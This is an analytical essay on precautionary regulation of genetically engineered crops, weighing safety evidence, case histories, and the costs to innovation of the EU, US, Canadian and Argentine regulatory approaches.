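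The argument for early release also depends on the regulator being able to stop in time. In the worked example, full release is better than waiting for laboratory results only if the loss from stopping is less than 100. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that when failures can spread through connected systems, early action based on poor information may work better than later action based on good information. They compare this to closing borders at the start of a pandemic. The comparison is helpful but makes early regulation look a little better than it should, because governments already know how infections spread and may not know what to restrict in a new technology.

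### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) that weighing costs and benefits is a mistake when the possible harm is ruin, by which they mean a loss that makes recovery impossible, such as human extinction.

They argue first that small risks of ruin add up. Taking a one in 10,000 risk of ruin once may seem reasonable, but if people take 10,000 such risks, the chance of ruin is about 63%, and it approaches certainty as they take more. Second, they treat the loss from ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, so even a tiny chance of ruin outweighs any finite benefit. If the loss in the worked example were infinite instead of 150, the regulator should never release the technology while any doubt remained.

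Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle only to harms that can spread through a whole system. They would allow ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because the damage from an accident is mostly local. They argue that harm from GMOs could spread because engineered plants can breed with wild ones and nobody can separate them again. Farmers also grow the same crops over huge areas, and most people eat them. In traditional breeding, they say, changes happen slowly and locally, so harmful varieties die out before they spread, but genetic engineering skips this process. They therefore want severe limits on GMOs unless developers can show with near-certainty that they are safe.

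A good safety record does not satisfy people who favor early restriction, because someone can survive several rounds of Russian roulette. They are right that a record is weak evidence about very rare disasters. If every release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, 1,000 releases would still have a 37% chance of passing without one.

Critics mostly object that the biology does not support the scenario. The Parrott Lab, a plant-science group at the University of Georgia, takes the fear to be that engineered genes will make one crop so attractive that the whole world grows it, and a disease will then destroy it. The lab replies that no crop variety can grow everywhere, because each must suit the local temperature, soil and day length. It adds that most plant diseases are also limited to certain conditions, that there is no known way for genes to move between crops on the necessary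 scale, and that a conventional crop could in theory cause the same disaster. These are good objections to the prediction of a global famine, but Taleb and colleagues also worry about slow damage to health from foods that nearly everyone eats.

The biologist Trevor Charles asked how the harm might spread. *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014) pointed to financial panics, power cuts and epidemics, and said that an argument about probability does not need biological citations any more than an analysis of roulette needs a carpenter. This reply is unconvincing, because a mathematician analysing roulette still has to know how many slots the wheel has. Whether an engineered gene could cause unlimited damage is a question about biology, and the argument does not apply to GMOs until someone answers it.

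Charles also asked why Taleb and colleagues' definition of GMOs should leave out methods such as mutation breeding. Their response cites a 2004 National Academy of Sciences report that ranked breeding methods by how likely they were to have unintended effects. Mutation breeding ranked as the most likely, above every kind of genetic engineering on the list. Using *Agrobacterium* to move a gene between closely related species ranked as less likely to have such effects than crossing those species conventionally. Taleb and colleagues reply that the ranking covered genetic changes and might differ for effects on whole organisms or ecosystems. That is possible, but the ranking is still a problem for a theory that puts engineering and conventional breeding in separate classes of risk.

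The mathematics has problems too. If any chance of an infinite loss is unacceptable, a far-fetched catastrophe counts as much as a likely one. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that life has survived trillions of natural variations. But then somebody has to decide which risks are small enough to ignore, which requires the kind of estimate the argument was meant to avoid. The claim that repeated risks lead to certain ruin also assumes that the risk does not shrink towards zero. If we learn something about the technique from harmless crops, each further release should worry us a little less.

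### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Allowing a new crop may cause an ecological accident, but banning it may leave farmers using a more harmful pesticide or without protection against a plant disease. A regulator that must avoid anything that might cause serious harm can therefore do neither. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others, partly because they tend to assume that nature is benign.

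In the worked example, suppose that waiting one period has its own 5% chance of an irreversible loss of 150, because a disease might destroy a crop that the new variety would have saved. Waiting is then worth 9 − 7.5 = 1.5, which is less than the 5 from releasing the technology immediately. Waiting still has option value, but the regulator has to count what might go wrong during the delay.

Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. Their principle allows people to cross the road because one person's accident does not kill everyone else. This answers the objection that precaution would forbid everyday activities. It does not help when both action and inaction could lead to ruin, because two infinite losses cannot be compared.

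Sunstein supports a narrower precautionary principle for possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. He argues that regulators should pay special attention to the worst outcomes and accept some losses to avoid them, but should also consider how large those losses are and whether the precaution could itself cause a catastrophe. This principle is more useful than the ruin argument because regulators can use it to compare options, although it gives no formula for how much loss to accept.

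Herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape would probably not qualify, because resistant weeds and escaped tolerance genes could be expensive and hard to reverse but would not threaten civilisation. A regulator can handle these risks by weighing the losses from delay against what trials and monitoring might reveal.

Sunstein's principle would cover some of the feared harms from AI and would support acting without an agreed probability. It would also require governments to consider the harm each restriction might do, including any dangers that the technology could have helped to prevent. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue from the precautionary principle in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how large that risk is.

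## What each approach did for safety

North Americans have eaten food from engineered crops since the mid-1990s, mostly as ingredients made from maize and soybeans, while Western Europeans have eaten very little. If such food often caused serious illness, Europe's stricter rules would have prevented a good deal of harm there, and the difference between the two regions might by now be visible in health statistics.

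### Disease trends in North America and Europe

For a 2016 review, a National Academies committee checked whether the illnesses that critics had blamed on engineered food became more common in the United States after 1996, when farmers there first grew engineered soybeans and maize. Where it could, the committee compared the American figures with British or western European ones.

| Condition | United States | Britain or western Europe |
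|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Some types rose and others fell, with no obvious change after 1996 | Similar patterns |
| Obesity | Rose until about 2009, no faster after 1996 | No comparison |
| Coeliac disease | Began rising before 1996 | Similar rise |
| Food allergy | Rising | Rising at about the same rate |
| Autism | Diagnoses rose sharply from the early 1990s | Similar rise |
| Chronic kidney disease | Rose from about 12% to 14% of adults by 2004, then levelled off | No comparison |

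The committee reviewed this and other evidence and found no sign that the engineered foods on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones.

The trends are good evidence against a large effect that appears within a few years, but they could not reveal a small one. Doctors in the United States diagnose about 1.7 million cancers a year, so a food that caused 1,000 more would raise the total by 0.06%. Some cancers also take decades to develop, and the American cancer figures stop in 2011, only 15 years after the first big plantings. The committee accepted that such a delay, or an unrelated improvement in health, could hide an effect.

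The measurements also differ. For food allergy, the American figures come from reports of children's allergies and the British ones from hospital admissions. Europeans have not avoided engineered crops completely, because their farm animals eat imported engineered soya.

### What feeding trials can detect

In an animal trial, researchers control what each animal eats. The usual test of a whole food lasts 90 days and compares rats fed the engineered crop with rats fed a close conventional relative. The EU made this test compulsory in 2013. The test's main weakness is that it cannot use very high doses. Toxicologists normally test a chemical at many times the amount people would eat, but a rat cannot eat a hundred times the normal amount of maize.

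Small groups of animals make harm even harder to detect. The National Academies calculated that one 90-day trial could reliably detect a rise in female rats' white blood cells only if the rise was about 35% or more. In another trial, researchers found no meaningful difference between rats fed ordinary rice and rats fed rice engineered to make a toxic kidney-bean protein. When they added a high dose of the protein to the feed, the weight of the rats' stomachs, intestines and pancreases changed. Either the protein was harmless inside the rice or the test was too weak to detect the harm.

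Livestock records cover far more animals. Between 1983 and 2011, American farms switched from conventional to mostly engineered feed, and their animals' health and growth continued to improve. Farmers would probably have noticed a serious problem, because their profits depend partly on how efficiently animals turn feed into meat. But most farm animals die young, so the records provide little evidence about diseases that develop slowly.

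The best-known claim of harm concerns NK603, a glyphosate-tolerant maize. Séralini, Clair and colleagues (2014) fed it to rats for two years and, in *Republished study*, reported tumours and liver and kidney damage. Another journal had published the study in 2012 and retracted it a year later. According to *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, each group had only ten males and ten females. The rats belonged to a strain whose females often develop mammary tumours anyway. The National Academies judged the study inconclusive and its statistics incorrect.

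The European Commission then paid for a larger trial, reported in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies* (Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues, 2019). The cancer study used 50 rats of each sex per group, from a strain with fewer spontaneous tumours. The researchers found no harm that they attributed to the maize.

One awkward result was that 27 of the 50 males that ate the most herbicide-sprayed maize died early, compared with 18 of 50 in the control group. Steinberg and colleagues attributed the deaths to weight gain, which other researchers have linked to earlier tumours. This is plausible but doesn't explain why these rats became heavier when they ate about as much as the others. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the trial compared four maize diets with the control diet in each sex, and eight such comparisons have roughly a one in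 five chance of producing at least one result this extreme by luck. Females on the same diet died less often than their controls.

*Published GMO studies find no evidence of harm* (2016) applies similar reasoning to several widely cited claims of harm and concludes that chance could explain the results. But a strict correction for chance also makes real effects harder to find. The National Academies estimate that a single study could need more than 1,000 animals to remain reasonably sensitive.

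### Is there a scientific consensus?

*Cornell Alliance for Science Evaluation of Consensus on Genetically Modified Food Safety* quotes a 2012 statement by the board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) that eating ingredients from engineered crops was "no riskier" than eating the same foods from conventionally improved plants. ENSSER, the network that opposes exempting gene editing, replied with a statement that more than 300 people signed.

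Hilbeck, Binimelis and colleagues (2015), in *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*, published that statement. They do not claim that engineered food is dangerous. They argue that the evidence is too thin and contradictory to support a general conclusion either way. In their view:

- Nobody had studied the health of people who ate engineered food, and nobody could trace who ate it in North America without labels.
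- Companies or their associates had carried out most of the reassuring feeding studies.
- Official endorsements were often more qualified than people claimed. The American Medical Association, for example, acknowledged a small potential for harm and wanted developers to notify regulators before sale.

In a survey of 62 life scientists, those with industry funding or training in molecular biology viewed engineered crops more favorably than publicly funded ecologists did.

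In *We Declare No Consensus!*, Folta (2015) replied that many scientific and medical bodies disagree and that the authors publicly oppose engineered crops. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* names seven such bodies. But a list of endorsements is weak evidence if the organisations relied on the same studies, and the authors' opposition does not make their criticisms wrong.

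The National Academies' review is a better reply because the committee went back to the original data. The committee also compared disease trends, which partly answers the complaint that nobody had looked at human populations, but it did not follow individuals who had eaten known amounts of engineered food.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hilbeck and colleagues have good reason to say that nobody can declare all engineered organisms safe and that each needs its own assessment. One can accept this and still believe that the engineered foods now on sale are as safe as conventional ones. The National Academies share some of their concerns and recommended public funding for independent follow-up when an early trial gives unclear results.

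Hilbeck and colleagues' argument from the Cartagena Protocol is much weaker. Many governments signed this treaty on engineered organisms, which shows that they were worried but not that the risk was large.

### Five cases

The next table shows whether each kind of trigger would have brought five problem organisms under review.

| Case | Problem | Process trigger | Product trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
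| Soybean with a Brazil-nut protein, 1996 | Known allergen | Yes | Yes |
| StarLink maize, 2000 | Animal feed entered human food | Yes | Yes |
| LibertyLink rice, 2006 | Experimental rice entered human food | Yes | Yes, if the trait counted as novel |
| Lenape potato, withdrawn 1970 | Natural toxins too high | No | Yes, if somebody measured the toxins |
| Hornless cattle, 2019 | Unnoticed bacterial DNA | Yes | Only if somebody looked for foreign DNA |

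**The Brazil-nut soybean.** Researchers tested the soybean's proteins with blood from people allergic to Brazil nuts, and antibodies in the blood reacted. The developer could not guarantee that the beans would stay out of human food, so it stopped the project before any regulator had to refuse it. The test was possible because scientists already knew that Brazil nuts cause allergies. No such blood exists for a protein that nobody has eaten. Pelletier (2005) notes that the FDA could not identify a way for producers to screen for unintended allergens when it adopted voluntary consultation in 1992.

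StarLink maize made an insecticidal protein, Cry9c, that broke down slowly in simulated stomach fluid, as some allergens do. The EPA therefore approved it only for animal feed. But American grain handlers commonly mix maize from different farms, and in 2000 campaigners found StarLink in taco shells.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, investigated reports of illness. According to CDC's *Epidemiological Investigation*, 51 people had reported reactions, but 23 did not meet its definition of a case. CBS News reported that the government tested blood from 17 people and found no allergic response to Cry9c. However, CDC had no blood from anyone known to be allergic to the protein, so it could not confirm that the test would detect such an allergy. Environmental Defense, a campaign group, objected that the investigators had not focused on the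 people most at risk, such as young children.

The trigger for regulatory review worked, and the assessors identified the right concern. The mistake was to approve the maize on a condition the grain trade could not meet. The EPA now approves insect-resistant crops of this kind either for all uses or not at all.

**LibertyLink rice.** In 2006 Bayer reported traces of an experimental herbicide-tolerant rice in the American long-grain crop. Field trials had ended years earlier, and USDA never established how the rice had entered the crop. Regulators saw no safety problem because approved crops already contained the added protein, and USDA deregulated the rice within months. But importing countries imposed tests and restrictions, American prices fell, and Bayer later agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million.

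Those losses came from the rice's legal status. American farmers were already growing a herbicide-tolerant rice bred through mutation, which could mix with other rice without breaking any biotechnology rule. The escape was still a warning, because a more dangerous experimental plant might have escaped the same way.

**The Lenape potato.** Like Lenape, another conventionally bred potato had a problem with natural toxins, and Sweden banned it from sale in the 1980s. Routinely testing all new potatoes for toxins would be a cheaper safeguard than fully reviewing a few.

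Conventional breeding can also increase possible allergens. According to the National Academies, one conventionally bred maize has two to three times the usual amount of a protein that is hard to digest. Critics had worried about the same protein in engineered insect-resistant maize, but researchers found no significant increase.

**The hornless cattle.** Of the five cases, this one best supports a process trigger. The American company Recombinetics edited dairy cattle to carry a natural gene variant that makes some other breeds hornless, so that calves would be spared the painful removal of their horns. The company reported no unintended changes. In 2019 FDA scientists announced that bacterial DNA used in the editing, including antibiotic-resistance genes, had remained in the genome, and they published the finding in a journal the following year.

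A rule about novel traits would probably not have covered these cattle, because hornlessness is a familiar trait. The FDA did cover them, because it regulates deliberate changes to an animal's DNA whatever the trait. Nobody has shown that the extra DNA would have harmed the animals or anyone who ate them. But many exemptions for gene editing rest on the assumption that no foreign DNA is left, and the developer was wrong about that. This mistake is an argument for official checks like those in the EU's 2026 law, rather than the self-assessment that SECURE allowed.

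### Resistant weeds and drifting herbicide

The best-documented harms from engineered crops have come from how farmers used them. Glyphosate-tolerant crops let American farmers spray the same herbicide over huge areas year after year. Resistant horseweed appeared in Delaware in 2000, and within a few years Georgia had resistant Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing weed that can ruin a cotton field.

Both kinds of trigger select plants for review one at a time, but weeds' resistance to a herbicide depends on how many farmers use it and how often. Even Canada's rule, which covers the right plants regardless of how breeders made them, does not limit farmers' total use of the herbicide.

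Seed companies responded with crops that tolerate additional herbicides. In 2014 the EPA approved Enlist Duo, a mixture of glyphosate and the older weedkiller 2,4-D, for use on engineered maize and soybeans. According to the National Academies, the EPA concluded from health tests that the mixture was no more toxic than its ingredients. In November 2015 the agency moved to withdraw the approval after new information suggested that the combination might be more harmful to other plants. A court ruling two months later left the product on the market while the EPA considered what to do.

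Dicamba caused much more trouble. APHIS cleared Monsanto's dicamba-tolerant soybeans and cotton in January 2015, and the company began selling seed before the EPA had approved a dicamba product to spray over the growing crops. Some farmers sprayed older products illegally. The EPA approved new formulations in late 2016, but dicamba can evaporate in hot weather and drift onto other fields. In 2017 it damaged an estimated 3.6 million acres of soybeans without the tolerance trait. Federal courts struck down EPA approvals in 2020 and 2024.

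A different trigger would not have stopped the drift. Rules on use would have helped more, such as a ban on spraying in hot weather or on selling the seed before the matching herbicide was ready. The EPA did regulate the use of insect-resistant crops, requiring many farmers to plant some ordinary maize or cotton as a refuge where susceptible insects could survive and breed with resistant ones. This rule at least addressed the cause of resistance, though some pests became resistant anyway.

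The EU avoided these particular problems because hardly anyone there grows engineered crops. They are the clearest example of harm that its regime prevented, although it was not designed to prevent them. European farmers still have resistant weeds from spraying conventional crops.

Keeping engineered crops out also meant losing a safety benefit, because insect-resistant varieties can reduce the need for insecticide. Lubieniechi, Van Eenennaam and Smyth, in *Regulation of animal and plant agricultural biotechnology*, cite an estimate that engineered crops reduced global pesticide use by 7.2% between 1996 and 2020. Hilbeck and colleagues cite reviews linking herbicide-tolerant crops to heavier herbicide use. Both could be right, since total pesticide use can fall while herbicide use rises. The total weight of pesticide used is also a crude measure of harm, because some pesticides are far more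 toxic than others.

### Did the rules work, or was the hazard small?

Nobody has shown that the genetic engineering in an approved food has made people ill. This could mean that regulators kept dangerous products off the market, or that there were hardly any to begin with.

*Could global norms enable definition of sustainable farming systems* quotes a report in which the World Health Organization credits existing regulations with the absence of confirmed health hazards. Lubieniechi and colleagues, who favour product-based rules, instead see evidence that the risk is low. They count 4,485 risk assessments since 1992, all of which concluded that commercial engineered crops were no riskier than comparable conventional ones.

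An example shows why the record fits both views. Suppose companies develop 200 crops. If 1 in 100 is harmful and regulators catch 95% of the harmful ones, the expected number of harmful crops reaching the market is 0.1. If only 1 in 2,000 is harmful and regulators catch none, the expected number is also 0.1. Either way, there is about a 90% chance that no harmful crop reaches the market. But abolishing the review would let through about two harmful crops in the first case and make no difference in the second.

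The two cases differ in how many harmful crops regulators catch, so rejected and abandoned products are more informative than approved ones. The Brazil-nut soybean is one example, but nobody has a reliable count because companies have little reason to publicise their failures. The 4,485 assessments cannot provide that count. Many of them cover the same crops in different countries, and they leave out plants that developers had already dropped, as do the reviews behind USDA's 2026 statement.

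Failures of control also help distinguish between the explanations. StarLink and LibertyLink rice reached consumers without approval for food use, and nobody confirmed any resulting illness. Since the rules had not kept these crops out of food, the lack of confirmed illness is some evidence that the hazard was small. The evidence is not strong, because nobody knew how much StarLink people had eaten and the protein in the rice was already familiar.

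Conventional breeding is the nearest thing to a control group. Most new varieties go on sale without this kind of review, and cases like Lenape seem to be rare. The National Academies' 2004 ranking of breeding methods placed genetic engineering within the conventional range for unintended effects. If that ranking is right, searching every engineered plant for unintended changes probably prevents little harm. The comparison is weaker for proteins new to the food supply, such as the one in StarLink, because ordinary crossing rarely introduces them.

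Comparing Europe's overall record with North America's is less useful because an engineered crop faced many of the same questions in both places. The National Academies note that the scientific elements of risk assessment are broadly similar across regulatory systems. The trigger for review matters more for plants such as herbicide-tolerant canola bred through mutation, which only Canada's rule can cover. Researchers could check whether Canadian assessors found problems in these plants that the other systems missed. If the assessors found none, extending review to conventional crops may have added little safety.

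The most direct approach is to test the suspected hazard, as NIH scientists did with polyoma in the 1970s, or to monitor people after a product goes on sale. The National Academies suggested checking whether populations that have eaten particular engineered foods for years have more allergic reactions to them than populations that have not. Their 2004 report had already called for allergy testing after sale, but by 2016 nobody had taken steps towards it.

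## What each approach did to innovation

Even rules that prevent little harm can keep useful crops off the market. They can make crops more expensive to develop, delay their sale, and influence which crops and developers survive and where companies do their research. Each of these effects needs separate evidence. A testing bill that Bayer could easily afford could end a university project, and a two-year delay may cost farmers more than all the tests cost the developer.

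### What a new trait costs

CropLife International, a global federation of agricultural biotechnology companies, commissioned the two best-known surveys of development costs. In both, large companies gave the amount they had spent on a single engineered trait approved for growing in two countries and for import in at least five. The consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed six companies in 2011 and reported an average of $136 million for traits introduced between 2008 and 2012. Another consultancy, AgbioInvestor, surveyed four companies in 2022 and reported $115 million for 2017 to 2022.

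The table gives the breakdown in millions of dollars. The earlier figures come from *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* (Phillips and Williams, 2023), and the later ones from *Genome Editing, R&D, and Heterogeneous Regulatory Regimes* (Beghin, This and Jones, 2024).

| Stage | 2008–2012 | 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 31.0 | 7.6 |
| Designing the DNA to insert | 28.3 | 13.4 |
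| Producing and selecting engineered plants | 13.6 | 21.8 |
| Breeding and wide-area testing | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| Studies for regulators | 17.9 | 32.9 |
| Registration and regulatory affairs | 17.2 | 10.3 |
| **Total** | **136.0** | **115.0** |

The share spent on the last two stages, which make up the cost of regulation, rose from 26% of the total to 38%, partly because companies cut spending on discovery by three-quarters. Regulatory spending itself also rose, from $35.1 million to $43.2 million.

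These averages are hard to check. Phillips and Williams explain that companies keep their compliance costs secret because they see skill at getting approvals as a competitive advantage. The industry also used the results to argue for more harmonised rules in the announcement of the 2022 survey, reposted as AgroPages' *How long and how much?* (2022). The surveys covered only big commodity crops that had succeeded in several countries, so they provide little information about a vegetable meant for one market.

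It is also unclear how much of the cost regulation caused. Phillips and Williams note that the earlier stages produce some of the evidence regulators want, so regulation's share could be higher. But a careful company would run some safety tests anyway, so it could also be lower.

The surveys cannot show whether Europe's approach costs more than North America's, because each figure covers approvals in at least seven countries. Phillips and Williams therefore collected 49 estimates by academic economists of what it costs to get one trait approved in one country. These averaged $7.8 million. They multiplied this average by seven to get about $55 million, which they considered roughly consistent with the industry's figure of $35.1 million.

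That multiplication probably counts the same tests several times. For herbicide-tolerant maize, the estimate is $5.9 million to $13.9 million in the United States, and the same in Argentina, Australia, China, Japan, Korea and the Philippines, probably because one set of safety studies serves all seven countries. The EU estimate is only slightly higher, at $6.1 million to $14.3 million. The direct cost of compliance for a transgenic crop therefore seems to have been similar in the United States and the EU, which fits with how similar their assessments were.

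Public projects can be far cheaper. ISAAA's *Cost of Developing a GM Crop Demystified* (2016) reports an estimate of $1.3 million to $1.5 million for developing and releasing a disease-resistant potato in one developing country, close to the cost of a conventionally bred variety. Phillips and Williams list an estimate of only $134,500 for getting a rice engineered to make beta-carotene approved in the Philippines. Some of these low figures may be optimistic. In the main set of 49, estimates made before a crop had finished its review averaged $1.1 million, while those based on completed reviews averaged $8.9 million. But the two groups cover different crops and countries, so optimism may explain only part of the gap.

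### What delay costs

Between the two industry surveys, the average time from discovery to sale rose from 13.1 years to 16.5. According to AgroPages, regulation took up 51.1% of the time in the later survey. That is a share of the combined length of all the stages, about 400 months. Because many stages overlap, the whole project takes only about 198 months, and removing regulation would not necessarily halve it. When Beghin and colleagues adapted the survey to gene-edited crops, they assumed that lighter rules would shorten development from 15 years to 10.

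Delay can reduce the benefits of a new crop much more than compliance costs do. Phillips and Williams describe a study of engineered crops in the Philippines that varied the two separately. Quadrupling compliance costs reduced the expected net benefit by 1% for an insect-resistant rice and 7% for a virus-resistant tomato. A three-year delay reduced it by 34% for the rice and 93% for the tomato. Economists estimated that a two-year pause in approving insect-resistant cotton cost Indian farmers more than $100 million.

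Companies can sometimes work around a delay in approval. Monsanto and AgrEvo began selling herbicide-tolerant canola in North America before Japan, an important customer, had approved it. They kept the new canola separate and sent it only to buyers in North America. By one estimate, starting two years early gained more than 100 million Canadian dollars, after subtracting the cost of keeping the crops apart.

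The trigger for regulation matters most for gene-edited crops, because it determines whether they face this process. Beghin and colleagues modelled the same edited crop under GMO rules and under the rules for conventional varieties. They ran the comparison three times, each time with different data, using a survey of experts, the 2022 company figures, and records from French research on wine grapes.

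| Source of the figures | Annual revenue to break even, conventional rules | Annual revenue to break even, GMO rules |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | $1.4 million | $3.4 million |
| Company survey | $11.3 million | $31.1 million |
| French grapevines | $0.6 million | $1.7 million |

Development cost 63% to 76% more under GMO rules, but the revenue needed to break even was about two and a half times as high or more. Break-even revenue rose more than cost mostly because of delay. The model stops counting revenue after 30 years, or 35 for grapes, so a crop that reaches the market late has fewer years to recover its development cost.

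Some of the gap depends on assumptions that might be wrong. In the company case, Beghin and colleagues assumed that an edited crop under the lighter rules would need half as much breeding and field testing. In all three cases, they assumed that buyers would accept a crop more slowly if the law called it a GMO. The second assumption is plausible in Europe, but it means the model includes consumers' attitudes as well as the cost of regulation.

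### Which crops reach farmers

In 2017 farmers in 24 countries grew 189.8 million hectares of engineered crops, according to *Impacts of the EU GMO regulatory framework for plant genome editing*. Engineered varieties made up about 95% of the soybeans, maize and canola in the United States and a similar share of the main crops in Canada. *The Economics of Regulating New Plant Breeding Technologies* (Wesseler, Politiek and Zilberman, 2019) puts the EU's area that year at 131,535 hectares, all of it planted with one insect-resistant maize, the only engineered crop approved for cultivation there.

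North America approved many more crops, but they varied little. Phillips and Williams report that four species (soybeans, maize, cotton and canola) dominated worldwide plantings in 2012, and nearly all of them had herbicide tolerance, insect resistance or both. High fixed costs are one reason, because a company needs a lot of planted land to recover them. If a company earned $10 a hectare from a new maize trait, at least 40 maize-growing countries would each be too small for it to recover even the lowest likely cost of approval within ten years.

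Counting refusals is a poor way to judge how strict a regime is. Phillips and Williams found that regulators had explicitly rejected few if any crops on safety grounds. Many countries without an approval had never received an application.

Field trials are an earlier sign of where developers expect to sell a crop. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* counts 1,687 notifications of EU field trials from 1991 to 2001, about 150 a year. From 2002 to 2018 there were 868, about 50 a year, and the number fell steadily after 2010. APHIS's *BRS Stakeholder Meeting* (2026) reports 120 permits and 14 notifications for outdoor release in the United States in fiscal year 2025. The figures are only roughly comparable, because a single authorisation may cover several sites.

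The process trigger alone cannot explain the EU's decline, since Europe had the same trigger in the 1990s, when trials were common. The requirements it set off later became heavier, and governments showed they might block a crop even after a favourable assessment. Opponents also destroyed trials. Beghin and colleagues cite a French research institute that spent €1 million over five years on engineered grapevines in Colmar before protesters ruined the experiment in 2010. A product-based law would not have protected those vines from people who objected to the technique.

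### European breeders after the 2018 judgment

The 2018 judgment in case C-528/16 allows a clearer before-and-after comparison because it put gene-edited plants under the full GMO rules on a single day. Jorasch (2020), in *Potential, Challenges, and Threats for the Application of New Breeding Techniques*, reports a survey of 62 plant-breeding companies by Euroseeds, the European seed industry's association. About 40% of small and medium-sized companies and a third of large ones said they had stopped or reduced research on gene editing and similar techniques after the judgment. All the large companies and about a fifth of the smaller ones said they had turned their product development towards markets outside the EU.

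There were only about six large companies, so "a third" means two. About half of the smaller companies kept at least some of their projects at the same level. Many used editing to find out what genes do and then bred the plants conventionally, and the judgment hardly affected this use of editing.

Wesseler and colleagues had asked Dutch breeders similar questions in February 2019. Of the 33 companies that replied, 70% agreed that the judgment had reduced their investment in CRISPR, although only about 45% said the technique was important to their product development. The smallest firms reported a smaller effect, probably because few could afford to invest in it anyway.

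Both surveys relied on companies' own accounts, and the companies wanted the law changed. Jorasch works for Euroseeds, which ran its survey to give the European Commission evidence for its review of the rules. The answers are still believable because they fit the incentives that the judgment created. Claudia Hallebach of the German seed company KWS gave an example in Managing IP's *European GMO ruling stems CRISPR patent pool efforts*. KWS had been promoting a scheme for breeders to share CRISPR patents, but the scheme became less urgent once it was unclear whether anyone could sell CRISPR-edited plants in Europe.

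Patent counts are weaker evidence. Wesseler and colleagues note that the EU accounted for only 4.8% of the world's agricultural CRISPR patent families, and suggest that strict crop rules have held back other fields too. But the EU's share in medicine was even lower, at 3.1%, and the GMO crop rules do not govern medical research. The simpler explanation is that Europe was behind in CRISPR for other reasons.

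### Developers and review times under SECURE

The American rules changed in 2020 and changed back in December 2024, so it is possible to compare applicants before, during and after SECURE. APHIS gives these shares for its reviews of engineered plants:

| Route | Large companies | Small and medium-sized companies | Public institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions, 1992–2020 | 75% | 21% | 4% |
| SECURE status reviews, 2021–2024 | 8% | 80% | 12% |
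| Petitions, fiscal year 2025 | 50% | 30% | 20% |

SECURE required much less data than a petition did. For example, *The Purple Tomato Story* reports that the developers of an engineered purple tomato reused evidence they had already assembled for the FDA when they applied to APHIS.

The reviews were also faster, though the initial review took longer than the planned 180 days. According to APHIS's *FY2024 Data Snapshot* (2024), status reviews took an average of 378 days in fiscal year 2023 and 233 in 2024, when the agency completed 63 of them. In contrast, the Breakthrough Institute's *Some Biotechnology Product Reviews Have Gotten Faster, Despite Changing Regulations* counts only 30 completed petitions from 2015 to 2025. None met the 180-day limit by its count, and only eight took less than 360 days, but APHIS says it met the limit once, for an orchid in fiscal year 2025.

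The table probably exaggerates how much SECURE helped small developers. Large companies often work with the same few crops and traits, so they could rely on earlier clearances and had less reason to apply. Developers could also request a status review early in development, whereas a petition usually needs field data, so some of the small developers' plants may never reach farmers.

Cheaper technology is a less convincing explanation for the change in applicants than the rule change, because CRISPR was still available in 2025, when the old rule returned and large companies' share of petitions rose again. This evidence is only suggestive, since the 2025 figures cover just ten applications.

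Returning to the old system did not slow decisions on edited plants that fall outside the rules. APHIS answered 69 "Am I Regulated?" inquiries in fiscal year 2025 in an average of 28 days, compared with a historical average of 190. A well-run office can work much faster under an old rule, at least when it only has to decide whether the rule applies.

### Argentina's two routes

Argentina is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Since 2015, the same national authorities have run both the ordinary approval process for GMOs and a separate process that decides, case by case, whether an organism made with a newer technique counts as a GMO.

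Goborna, Whelan and colleagues describe the second route in *Genomic Editing* (2022). A developer fills in a form about the organism and the changes to its DNA. Officials and an expert commission then check whether it contains a "novel combination of genetic material", meaning that a stretch of DNA from a defined genetic construct has become a stable part of the organism's genome. If it does, the organism must go through GMO approval, which takes several years. If not, Argentina treats it like any conventional product. Under the 2021 version of the rules, the commission must answer within 80 working days.

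An oilseed rape made herbicide-tolerant by a one-letter edit to its ALS gene would presumably count as conventional, while a transgenic oilseed rape with the same tolerance would be a GMO. Because the procedure doesn't list approved techniques, the government does not have to rewrite it whenever someone invents a new editing tool.

Developers can also ask for a preliminary answer while a product is still a design. They have to apply again when it is finished, so officials can check that it matches the design. With the early answer, a small company knows what regulation is likely to cost before it has spent much money, and may find it easier to attract investors.

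*Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics* (Whelan, Gutti and Lema, 2020) compares the organisms that had gone through each route. In the first two decades, only large multinationals got GMOs approved in Argentina, and one of them accounted for 40% of the approved engineered crops. On the new route, small Argentine companies and research institutes developed about half of the products that officials classed as conventional, and small foreign companies developed most of the rest.

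The new products were also more varied. They included animals and a fungus-resistant plant. Researchers had repeatedly engineered fungus resistance into transgenic plants, but none of those plants had reached the market. Products were clearing the new route much faster than GMOs had ever cleared the old one, and in three years the new route had attracted more developers than the GMO route had in 23.

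This is consistent with heavy regulation keeping small developers out, but the two groups differ in other ways too. CRISPR is cheaper and easier to use than the methods behind the first engineered crops. The GMO figures also go back to 1996, when few small Argentine companies could have done such work under any rules. The two routes also cover different products, because a plant that needs a gene from another species is not eligible for the quicker one.

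The counts also measure different things. An approved GMO is a finished organism that has passed a safety assessment. Goberna and colleagues report 35 consultations between 2015 and 2021, but 60% of them concerned hypothetical products. The other 14 concerned real products, though clearance does not mean that farmers ever grew them. The 2020 comparison had three authors, two of whom worked for Argentina's biotechnology directorate, which had a stake in the policy's success.

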